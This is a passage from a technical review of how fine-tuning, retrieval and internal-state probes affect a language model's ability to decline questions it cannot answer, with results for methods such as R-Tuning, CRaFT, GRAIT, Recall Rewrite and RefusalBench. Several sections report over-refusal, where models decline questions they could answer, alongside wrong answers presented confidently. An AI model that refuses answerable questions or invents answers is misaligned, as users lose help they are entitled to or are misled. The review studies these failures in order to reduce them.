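It isn't clear why scattered freezing works. Shen and colleagues argue that training fewer weights limits how far the model's internal vectors can move. But LoRA trains far fewer than 20% of the weights, and after LoRA the same model declined none of these questions appropriately. This may be because LoRA's product BA can change every entry of the matrix it is added to, while scattered freezing leaves four out of five entries unchanged. To test this, an experiment would have to match the two methods for learning rate and facts learned.

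Of the studies in the table below, only Shen and colleagues' tested how freezing affects a model's ability to decline questions it can't answer. Yu and colleagues measured refusal in SR-KI, but without the freeze they propose. The other studies measured retained facts or abilities, and a model can keep these while losing the ability to decline. "Projection" means different things in different rows, so success with the output projection or the down-projections is not evidence for freezing SR-KI's adapters.

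| Source | What is frozen | What it protected | What it cost | Measured knowledge refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Probably SR-KI's adapters, while Qwen's weights train | Untested | Unknown | Yes, but not with this freeze |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Everything except attention | Held-out facts: 93% correct, compared with 78% | Almost all new facts: 1% learned, compared with 95% | No |
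| Aguilar | Attention and 35% of feed-forward weights, chosen by drift-value | General ability: 50%, compared with 26% | No visible loss of recall for 150 facts | No |
| Wang and colleagues (LoKI) | Everything except selected down-projection rows | General ability: 1.2% lost, compared with 16.1% | No loss on the new task, but hours of scoring beforehand | No, only whether to call a function |
| Han and colleagues | The whole output projection | Prediction of old text: 74.4% of forgetting removed | 4.4% less learning | No |
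| Shen and colleagues | A random 80% of all weights | Appropriate refusals: 81%, compared with 0% | Almost no loss of new facts when combined with the KL penalty | Yes |

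## Training the model to decline alongside the new facts

Freezing weights and penalising changes can only preserve refusals that a model already makes. A model that never declined well, or has lost the ability, needs refusals in its training data. Most methods follow the same four steps, which researchers call refusal-aware tuning.

1. Ask the model every question in the training set.
2. Where it answers correctly, keep the original answer as the training target.
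3. Where it answers wrongly, change the target to "I don't know".
4. Train the model on both groups together.

The method goes back to *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), though the paper's main version leaves out the third step. It keeps the correct answer to every question and adds "I am sure" if the model got it right or "I am unsure" if it didn't. Later researchers took up the paper's variant, which replaces the answer. When the goal is to add facts, the main version could teach the model a fact and doubt about it together, because it still shows the right answer to an unfamiliar question. The model might then keep expressing doubt after it has learned the fact. The variant that replaces the answer never shows the model the fact.

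Zhang and colleagues scored how well a model's confidence ranked its right answers above its wrong ones, with 100 as a perfect score. On MMLU, the 13-billion-weight LLaMA scored 69 after R-Tuning and 52 after ordinary fine-tuning, but the 7-billion-weight version scored only one point higher with R-Tuning than with ordinary fine-tuning. They also labeled questions without knowing the correct answers, by asking the model each question ten times and marking the half with the most varied answers as unsure.

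### Over-refusal and two corrections

Refusal-aware tuning can make a model decline questions it used to answer. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 45% to 29%. One cause is that similar questions get opposite targets. In the paper's example, a model knows which city O'Hare Airport is in but not which city Chicago Rockford Airport is in. The model represents the two questions almost identically, yet it is trained to answer one and decline the other.

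Their method, CRaFT, which Son and colleagues used for their knowledge training, chooses examples more carefully. For open-ended questions, it samples ten answers to each and records how many are right and how consistent they are. It then runs a short trial fine-tuning on the questions the model knows best and tests the model on all the questions again. A question the model usually gets wrong can become a refusal example only if the trial made the model worse at it. From the remaining questions, CRaFT selects the known ones with the most consistent answers and the unknown ones with the least consistent answers, with four unknown questions for every known one.

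*GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) selects refusal examples by their gradients, which show how training on each example would change the model's weights. It keeps the examples whose gradients best match the average for unknown questions, then reduces the influence of those that would also push the model to decline questions it can answer.

The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B. Subtracting both percentages in a pair from 100% gives the share of questions the model declined. The R-Tuning row uses the replacement variant, and "instruction only" means telling the model, without further training, to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know the answer.

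| Method | MMLU: right / wrong | TriviaQA: right / wrong | Natural Questions: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% / 33.1% | 66.8% / 33.2% | 40.3% / 59.7% |
| Instruction only | 50.0% / 17.0% | 53.9% / 20.8% | 31.1% / 38.6% |
| R-Tuning | 63.9% / 21.6% | 56.6% / 28.3% | 25.1% / 74.9% |
| CRaFT | 53.3% / 9.6% | 57.8% / 27.7% | 27.0% / 57.6% |
| GRAIT | 50.4% / 6.9% | 55.3% / 18.3% | 21.9% / 38.8% |

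On MMLU, the corrections made the model decline far more often. They did not restore the right answers that R-Tuning had lost, and the model lost about one more right answer for each additional wrong answer it avoided. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The team's truthful helpfulness score counts a wrong answer here as heavily as two right ones, because the original model gave two right answers for every wrong one. By that score, R-Tuning gets 20, CRaFT 34 and GRAIT 36. If right and wrong answers counted equally, the three would score nearly the same.

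The models tested on Natural Questions had trained on TriviaQA, so the results show whether the training carries over to another dataset. R-Tuning declined none of the questions. The plain instruction produced about as many wrong answers as GRAIT, and its share of right answers was nine points higher. The instruction is therefore worth trying before refusal-aware tuning, if only as a baseline.

GRAIT's gains came mostly from choosing good refusal examples. Its MMLU score fell from 36 to 21 without that selection, but only to 35.5 without the weighting. The score also depended on which known questions were used. It was 36 with questions the model answered reliably, 20 with a random choice of known questions, and 13 with those it knew least well. Clear examples of known and unknown questions seem to teach the distinction better than borderline ones. However, the examples that most encouraged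 warranted refusals also tended to encourage unwarranted ones (a correlation of 0.89), and the team concludes that over-refusal can be reduced but not eliminated.

### Labels made before injection go out of date

The second cause of over-refusal Zhu and colleagues identify is that a model's knowledge changes during training. CRaFT's trial fine-tuning uses only questions the model already answers well, so it adds no facts. Even so, Llama 3 8B improved on 69% of the MMLU questions where it had given the right answer a probability below 0.5. Training on "I don't know" labels assigned before this fine-tuning would have taught the model to decline some questions it could now answer.

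Knowledge injection makes this much worse because it is meant to turn unknown answers into known ones. Suppose the company labels questions about its 40,000 facts before adding those facts to the model. Nearly all the labels would be "I don't know", and training on them would teach the model to decline the questions the company wants it to answer.

When training facts into the weights, it is safer to add them before refusal training, then ask the model all the questions again and label each question by the new answer. Questions about facts the model failed to learn then become refusal examples. The company should also add questions about facts it has deliberately left out, such as who manages the Porto warehouse. It would have to repeat refusal training after each later batch of facts, since even a small batch can eliminate a model's refusals. Refusal training also changes the model, so the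 company should test recall of the new facts again at the end.

In the attention route, the right label depends on which facts are loaded with the question. "Who manages the warehouse in Lisbon?" can appear in one training example with its triple in the KB and the manager's name as the target, and in another without the triple and with a refusal as the target. The model can fit both examples only by checking the KB. These labels stay correct when the company's facts change, because each label depends on the small KB in its own example and not on what the model knows.

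### Errors about familiar subjects

Refusal training seems to work best when the model knows nothing about the subject. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sorted the wrong answers of Llama 3 8B by whether the model had used something it had learned about the subject. To test this, they blocked attention from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how far the model's predictions shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated. They called the other errors unassociated.

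If a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", it makes an associated error, because it has seen Obama and Chicago mentioned together so often. If it gives "Portland" as the birthplace of the little-known Brenda Johnston, the error is unassociated.

The researchers then trained the model on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 refusals that replaced errors of one kind. They tested it on 200 questions of each kind.

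| Errors replaced with refusals | Unassociated errors declined | Associated errors declined | Correct answers declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
| Associated | 23.5% | 33% | Not given |

After the first kind of training, the model declined associated errors no more often than questions it had originally answered correctly. It had learned to recognise unfamiliar subjects, which didn't help with wrong answers about familiar ones. Training directly on associated errors barely helped. Classifiers that used the model's internal vectors also had difficulty with associated errors. The best one ranked an unassociated error as more suspicious than a correct answer 93% of the time, but an associated error only 69% of the time.

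This could be a serious problem after injection, because adding facts makes their subjects familiar. Before training, the model knows nothing about the Porto warehouse, so any manager it names is a guess based on no association with the warehouse. Once it has learned the warehouse's address, its opening hours and who signs for deliveries, it might give that person's name when asked for the manager. Nobody appears to have tested this with injected facts. But if Cheang and colleagues' result also applies to them, a refusal set made of invented names would train the model only for the easier case of declining questions about unfamiliar subjects.

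### When the instruction to decline is missing

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), a different team from KBLaM's, rewarded a model for its replies instead of giving it replies to copy (*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*). For short questions, the reward was 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal, 0 for a wrong answer and −0.2 for a reply in the wrong format. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is p, so declining is better only when p is below 10%. A company that wants more caution could raise the reward for refusing or penalise wrong answers.

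Even this mild incentive had a large effect. When a quarter of the maths problems in training were unanswerable, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a separate set of unanswerable problems rose from 5.5% to 78%. On TriviaQA, its wrong answers fell from 66% to 19%, while its right answers rose from 34% to 41%. Another model, MiMo-7B, gave far fewer wrong answers within the first 40 training steps, but its accuracy rose mostly afterwards, which suggests that models learn to decline questions faster than they learn to answer them correctly.

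The same researchers then tested whether a model would decline only when instructed to. They trained a model with an instruction to say "I don't know" in half of the prompts. When they tested it without the instruction, its accuracy on unanswerable questions was zero.

That result is surprising, given that half the training looked like the test. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning can reward only replies the model produces. If the model never tried declining without the instruction, it never earned the 0.1 for doing so. Ordinary refusal-aware tuning should be less prone to this because it writes the refusal into the target. But Wang and colleagues describe the experiment only briefly, without naming the model or the test questions, so it is better evidence that this failure can happen than that it usually does. They recommend keeping the instruction in the system prompt,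 the text a developer places before every conversation. Since someone may later edit that prompt, the refusal test without the instruction is especially important.

### Ending the training on familiar facts

Dang and colleagues propose a simpler measure, KnownPatch, which places a small number of facts that the model already knows at the very end of training. In their experiments, all the earlier examples were new to the model, and the familiar ones made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the data. They compared KnownPatch with shuffling the same examples together and with training only on familiar facts.

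With 5% familiar facts at the end, the model recovered much of the accuracy it would otherwise have lost on held-out facts. With 20%, its accuracy came very close to that of the model trained only on familiar facts, and was slightly better on real-world questions. The method still helped when the familiar facts left out one attribute, such as birth years. It also restored much of the model's attention to the names in the questions.

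Filtering has to find every fact the model doesn't know, because a few new facts can do a lot of damage if they are the only examples of their kind. KnownPatch needs only some facts that the model certainly knows, which are much easier to find. Moving the new facts to an earlier stage of training doesn't help either. When Dang and colleagues added new birth years through further pretraining, accuracy on birth years the model already knew fell from 66% to 56% in a short run, and from 82% to 13% in a run with ten times as much data.

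However, these tests again included no unanswerable questions, so they didn't measure refusal. KnownPatch could make refusal worse, because its last training examples are all confident answers, and adding familiar facts removed the remaining refusals in one of Pletenev and colleagues' runs. A variation would end the training on a mixture of familiar facts and refusals. This is untested, but Son and colleagues found that the order of refusal training matters, which gives some reason to try it.

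### Training only on what the model knows

Becker and colleagues go further and remove unfamiliar facts from the training data. Their best method, Recall Rewrite, uses a helper model to break each training reply into separate claims and write five questions about each claim that requires knowledge. The base model answers each question twice. A claim stays if answers to at least two of the questions support it and answers to no more than two contradict it. The helper model then rewrites the reply without the claims that fail this test, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

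For Qwen3-4B, this removed 21% of the claims that required knowledge and turned 302 of 3,467 replies into refusals. The processing cost about $44. The table compares a model trained on the processed replies with one trained on the originals, using UnknownBench with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Subset | Training | Refusal recall | Refusal precision | Answerable questions declined |
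|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | Ordinary | 56.6% | 83.1% | 12% |
| FalseQA | Recall Rewrite | 64.1% | 74.0% | 23% |
| NEC | Ordinary | 43.9% | 79.0% | 12% |
| NEC | Recall Rewrite | 66.3% | 71.4% | 27% |
| RefuNQ | Ordinary | 50.7% | 67.7% | 24% |
| RefuNQ | Recall Rewrite | 79.1% | 62.6% | 47% |

Recall rose on every subset, but the model also declined about twice as many of the questions it should have answered. On FalseQA, the extra mistakes outweighed the extra warranted refusals. Some of this over-refusal may come from faulty training data, since the helper model sometimes wrote a refusal when it had removed few or no claims.

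A second experiment separates the effect of the refusals from the effect of the facts in the other replies. The researchers trained three models on the same 302 refusals and the same 1,777 prompts with ordinary replies, varying only the claims in the ordinary replies. They gave each model their test of 500 subjects and 500 biographies.

| Claims in the ordinary replies that the model knew | Subjects declined | Biographies declined |
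|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97 | 214 |
| 50% | 45 | 13 |
| 0% | 22 | 4 |

About 15% of the examples in each of the three training sets were refusals, yet one model declined 214 biographies and another declined 4. The number of claims per reply also differed somewhat, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Examples that reward the model for stating things it doesn't know can cancel out the effect of examples that reward it for declining when it doesn't know.

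Recall Rewrite cannot add the company's 40,000 facts, because they are precisely the claims it would delete. Becker and colleagues say that adding facts isn't the method's aim. Like attention-only training, it suits a company that keeps its facts outside the model. The experiment also suggests that mixing refusals into a set of new facts may not be enough to preserve the model's ability to decline. Adding the facts first and training on refusals afterwards might avoid the conflict, because the facts would then count as known.

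### Why 20% unanswerable questions weren't enough for SR-KI

Refusals made up 20% of each training batch for SR-KI, but the system still had trouble declining questions as its knowledge base grew. The share of refusals could have been too small, the unanswerable questions too easy, or the training knowledge bases too small.

A low share of unanswerable training questions is the least convincing explanation, since KBLaM's share was lower still and Becker and colleagues' three models behaved very differently with the same share. A larger share mainly makes a model more likely to decline when it is unsure, which helps little if a wrong fact looks like a good match. Suppose an attention pattern is ten times as likely when the correct fact is present as when it is missing. A model trained on 20% unanswerable questions should then estimate a 2.4% chance that the fact is missing when this pattern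 occurs. Raising the share to 50% would increase the estimate only to 9%, so the model would still answer.

The size of the training KBs fits the results better, since Yu and colleagues' system had trouble declining only when its KB exceeded the 1,000 entries it trained with. But size can't be the whole explanation, because KBLaM kept its recall with KBs about 100 times as large as those it trained on. KBLaM's size correction and easier unanswerable questions may have helped.

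Adding facts may weaken the model's ability to decline by making unanswerable questions harder to recognize. The training questions cover more than 140,000 triples, and a training KB of 1,000 entries holds about 500 facts once each has its letter ID. If the entries were a random sample, any other fact about the subject of an unanswerable question had only about a 0.4% chance of being in the same KB. In the test, 40,000 entries hold about 20,000 of the 21,253 available facts, so the chance rises to 94%. SR-KI may therefore have learned to decline when nothing in the KB resembled the question, but it was tested on KBs that contained nearly all the other available facts about the subject.

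This explanation suggests a fix that would let the model practise on the near matches of a large KB without using more memory. For each unanswerable question, one could fill the KB's 1,000 places with the closest matches from all 140,000 triples, leaving out only the answer. The answerable questions would need equally close wrong entries in their KBs, or the model could learn to decline whenever it saw many similar facts. To compare the three explanations, one could train one version of the model this way, one with random entries but 40% unanswerable questions, and one with 10,000 random entries per question. One could then measure each version's refusal recall and precision at 40,000 entries.

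## Keeping facts outside the model and deciding at answer time

A company could leave the model unchanged, have a search system place a few relevant facts in the prompt, and rely on the model to decline when those facts don't contain the answer. The weights then keep whatever ability to decline they had. But researchers have found that retrieved text can cause a model both to answer wrongly and to decline questions it could have answered.

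### Retrieved text that leads to wrong answers

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) defines retrieved text as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. For example, a passage with the Porto warehouse's address is relevant to a question about the warehouse's manager, but not sufficient. Given one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly judged whether the text was sufficient in 93% of 115 human-labelled cases.

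Adding retrieved text made models decline less often. The share of questions declined fell from 84% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 100% to 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 34% to 31% for GPT-4o. Some of this drop is welcome because the text often contained the answer, but declining less is harmful when the text doesn't contain it. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, report that Google's smaller Gemma model answered 10% of questions wrongly with no text and 66% with insufficient text. Questions with insufficient text may also be harder, so the text may not account for the whole increase.

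Even so, large models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient text, mostly because they already knew the answer or could infer it. A rule that declined all such questions would lose those correct answers.

Telling a model to decline when the supplied text lacks the answer doesn't always work. In *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro batches of Wikipedia pages without the answer and told it to reply "Answer not found in the given context" if the answer was missing. It gave a false answer 54% of the time. Adding up to eight worked examples, some showing correct refusals, made no significant difference.

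### Retrieved text that leads to needless refusals

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, found the opposite error. They tested Qwen2.5-7B with no documents, with ten irrelevant documents that resembled relevant ones, and with one relevant document among nine irrelevant ones. The counts below come from their published percentages, which imply 300 questions. "Known" questions are those the model could usually answer from memory.

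| | No text | Ten irrelevant documents | One relevant, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known questions declined | 0 of 152 | 54 of 152 | 0 of 152 |
| Unknown questions declined | 8 of 148 | 55 of 148 | 0 of 148 |
| Questions answered correctly | 120 of 300 | 32 of 300 | 259 of 300 |

When given only irrelevant documents, Qwen declined 36% of the questions it knew the answers to and 37% of those it didn't. The documents made it decline more often but did not make it better at selecting which questions to decline.

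This conflicts with Joren and colleagues' results less than it seems to. Qwen declined almost no questions without text, so its refusal rate could hardly fall, whereas Gemini had declined them all and could only decline fewer. The text that Joren and colleagues retrieved also often contained the answer.

Refusal training can make a model more likely to decline questions it could answer when the retrieved documents are irrelevant. After R-Tuning with no documents in the training prompts, Qwen declined 68% of the known questions when the prompt contained ten irrelevant documents. Including irrelevant documents in the training prompts reduced this to 27%. Refusal training for a search-based system should therefore include the kind of text the system will retrieve.

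In *RefusalBench* (EACL 2026), Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues tested more than 30 models and found both errors. They took questions that leading models could answer from the supplied text and introduced flaws, such as a missing fact or a contradiction. To score, a model had to decline and give the right reason. Claude Sonnet 4 did best with a single document, succeeding 73% of the time. With several documents, its score fell to 36%, and DeepSeek-R1 did best at 47%.

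Models declined more often than these scores suggest, because a refusal for the wrong reason counted as a failure. When the flaw was missing information, the models answered anyway 12% of the time on average with one document and 57% with several. The two tests used different questions, so the number of documents may not explain the whole gap.

With one document, GPT-4o answered only 4% of the questions it should have declined, but it declined over 60% of those it should have answered. Models that made fewer errors of one kind tended to make more of the other (a correlation of −0.78). The answerable questions contained small flaws meant to test for excessive caution, so models would probably decline fewer ordinary answerable questions. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer improved its refusals by less than one percentage point. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so a company should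 test the one it plans to use.

### What an instruction to decline can't catch

Telling a model to decline can work well when the answer is simply missing from the text it is given. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (August 2026), Setiawan tested three models with 4 to 8 billion weights. Each prompt contained five passages and an instruction to abstain if they didn't provide enough information. When the answer was missing, the models answered at most about 1% of the questions.

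That is far better than Gemini's 54%. Five passages may be easier to check than a batch of full Wikipedia pages, and Setiawan's reply format also forced the model to choose explicitly between "answer" and "abstain". However, when the passages did contain the answer, the instruction reduced the share of questions answered from 92% to 79%, and nearly half of the lost answers had been correct.

Setiawan then replaced the correct answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one, such as Anne Archer for the singer Tami Lynn, and placed the passage among four others that contained no answer. Despite the same instruction, the models answered 42% of these questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. When asked to reason first, the models still answered 38% of the questions. The instruction covers missing information, but a false passage appears to supply the answer.

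A second check compared each answer with one the model gave from memory. The system declined if the two conflicted and the model was at least 50% confident in the answer from memory. This reduced the share of misleading questions it answered to 13%. But when the passages were sound, the check also discarded half of the model's correct answers.

This check would work poorly for injected facts. A model has no stored knowledge of who manages a private warehouse, so it has nothing to compare with the text. If the company supplies a fact to correct the model's outdated knowledge, the check may reject the correction.

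### Using uncertainty to decide

A system can also use a separate rule to decide when to decline, instead of relying on the model to write a refusal. Joren and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict wrong answers from the model's stated confidence and another model's judgement of whether the text was sufficient to answer the question. The operator chooses how much risk of a wrong answer to accept, and the system declines when the predicted risk is higher. Among the questions the system answered, the share it got right was up to about 10% higher with both signals than with confidence alone. Adding the sufficiency judgement didn't help Gemma on one set of difficult questions, where the classifier gave that judgement no weight.

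Zhou and colleagues instead compare the model's uncertainty with and without the retrieved text. They ask the model the same question 16 times and measure how much its answers vary. Their method has three steps:

1. Measure uncertainty without the text. If it is below a cut-off, the model probably knows the answer.
2. Add the text and measure the change in uncertainty. A second cut-off on this change helps show whether the text supplied the answer.
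3. If the answer still seems unknown, decline when uncertainty is above a final cut-off.

If the model names nine different managers for the Porto warehouse without the text but gives the same name 15 times out of 16 with it, the text probably supplied that name. But the name could still be the Lisbon manager's, because text that nearly matches the question can make a model consistently wrong.

The table shows results with ten irrelevant documents. The first figure in each pair is overall accuracy, which counts correct answers and warranted refusals. The second is the share of known questions that the model declined.

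| Model | No cut-off | One cut-off | Zhou and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29% / 36% | 44% / 77% | 52% / 28% |
| Trained with irrelevant documents | 62% / 27% | 67% / 46% | 73% / 18% |
| Trained with relevant documents | 40% / 0% | 68% / 24% | 70% / 11% |

A single cut-off improved accuracy but caused heavy over-refusal. First checking what the model knew avoided much of this over-refusal and raised accuracy by a further 1 to 9 points. Some over-refusal remained, most clearly in the last row, where a model that had previously declined no known questions now declined 11% of them.

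The method needs about 32 sampled answers per question, 16 with the text and 16 without it. It also lets the model ignore the text and answer from memory, which wouldn't suit a company that wants every answer to come from its records. If the facts are private, the first step should rarely apply, and the result depends mostly on how the text changes the model's uncertainty.

### Reading the decision from the model's internal state

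In *You Only Pass Once* (August 2026), Luo, He and colleagues avoid repeated sampling by using a frozen model's internal vectors to decide whether to answer. Like Son and colleagues, they compute a direction from the difference between two averages. They take the average vector for questions whose passage contains the answer and subtract the average vector for questions whose passage doesn't. A new question's score is the dot product of its vector with this direction, and the system declines if the score is below a cut-off.

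The table shows how often four methods correctly judged whether a passage contained the answer, averaged over four datasets. All used Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Tested on the dataset used to build it | Tested on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 71% | 71% |
| Fixed direction | 83% | 80% |
| Small trained network that edits the internal vectors | 84% | 68% |
| LoRA | 91% | 69% |

The trained methods did best on familiar data, but on new data they did slightly worse than simply asking the model. The fixed direction carried over much better, though its advantage came mainly from questions that require combining several facts. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, asking the model was just as accurate (86%), so a staff directory with simple questions might gain little from it.

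For each new dataset, Luo and colleagues reset the cut-off to the median score, which requires no labels. This works because exactly half of their questions were unanswerable. If only 5% of a company's questions were unanswerable, a system using the median cut-off would still decline half of all questions, including at least 47% of the answerable ones. To choose a suitable cut-off, the company would need labelled examples or a good estimate of how many questions are unanswerable.

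This approach might also help a model that no longer declines on its own. Luo and colleagues trained several small add-ons using only answerable questions, which largely stopped the models from declining. Using the internal score to decide whether to answer then raised the share of questions handled correctly by 23 to 48 percentage points.

However, training also changed the vectors that the direction scores. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the chance that the score ranked a sufficient case above an insufficient one fell from 96% to 81% after LoRA training. A small correction network restored it to 96%. The LoRA training taught a task, not new facts, but anyone who injects facts should recheck the direction afterwards.

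### A cut-off on the best match

KBLaM and SR-KI already compute a score for how well each fact matches a question. A system could take the highest score at the retrieval layer and return the fixed refusal if that score is below a cut-off. It would have to use the scores from before softmax, because the scores after softmax don't show how good the best match is. Neither system appears to have a published test of this, so it is only a design suggestion.

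The cut-off would need resetting as the KB grows, because more facts mean more chance matches. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, a fixed cut-off let through 3% of unanswerable questions with 1,000 facts and 72% with 40,000.

Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, derived a formula for this effect in search systems and compared it with real data. In one of their better systems, a string of random letters outranked the correct passage for 2.1% of queries with 100,000 such strings, 3.3% with a million and 7.0% with 100 million. Scaling up the first figure as if the strings were independent would predict 19% at a million. The true rise was slower, probably in part because the strings' vectors were similar to one another. A company should therefore measure the right cut-off at each KB size instead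 of calculating it:

1. Load the current KB and record the highest score for several hundred answerable and unanswerable questions, including unanswerable ones with near matches.
2. Choose a cut-off that gives an acceptable balance between invented answers and over-refusal.
3. Check it on separate questions, and repeat the process whenever the KB grows substantially.

If no cut-off gives an acceptable balance, too many wrong facts score as high as correct ones, and the scores themselves need improving.

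The closest tested design is GRACE, an editing method from *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022). GRACE stores each correction as a key and a value, and uses it only if the model's internal vector for a question lies within that key's cut-off distance. Otherwise, the unedited model answers. The company could replace that fallback with a refusal. If a new correction falls close to one with a different answer, GRACE shrinks both cut-offs to half the distance between the keys, so questions must match a key more closely where similar facts accumulate.

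A strict rule can miss valid questions. *MEMOIR* (2025) reports that after 15,000 edits to Llama 3, GRACE scored 0.99 on the edited questions and 1.00 on leaving unrelated answers unchanged, but only 0.28 on rephrasings of the edited questions. If the fallback were a refusal, many employees who worded a question differently would be wrongly told that the knowledge base had no answer.

*One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) addresses the need to reset the cut-off. The paper tries several cut-offs in a system that stores edits, and checks whether altered versions of each question still retrieve the right edit. A small language model then checks whether the new question and the stored one concern the same entity. For a question about the Porto warehouse's manager, this check would reject a stored fact about Lisbon's manager but could accept one about the Porto warehouse's address, so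 a knowledge-base system would also have to check that the relation matches.

Attention scores may not be the best signal for a cut-off. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) reports that average attention to a stored record did not consistently track accuracy. SR-KI's attention loss also depends only on the differences between scores, so a score of 4 may indicate a good match for one question and a poor match for another. The company could test the sentence encoder's similarity scores instead.

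Another option is to look facts up outside attention and return an explicit result. *KARLA* (2026) trains a model to query a knowledge base while it writes. In 10% of the training queries, a failure marker replaces the fact, and the model learns to continue from its own knowledge. A company could instead train the model to decline when it sees that marker. The lookup would still need a reliable rule for deciding that no fact matches.
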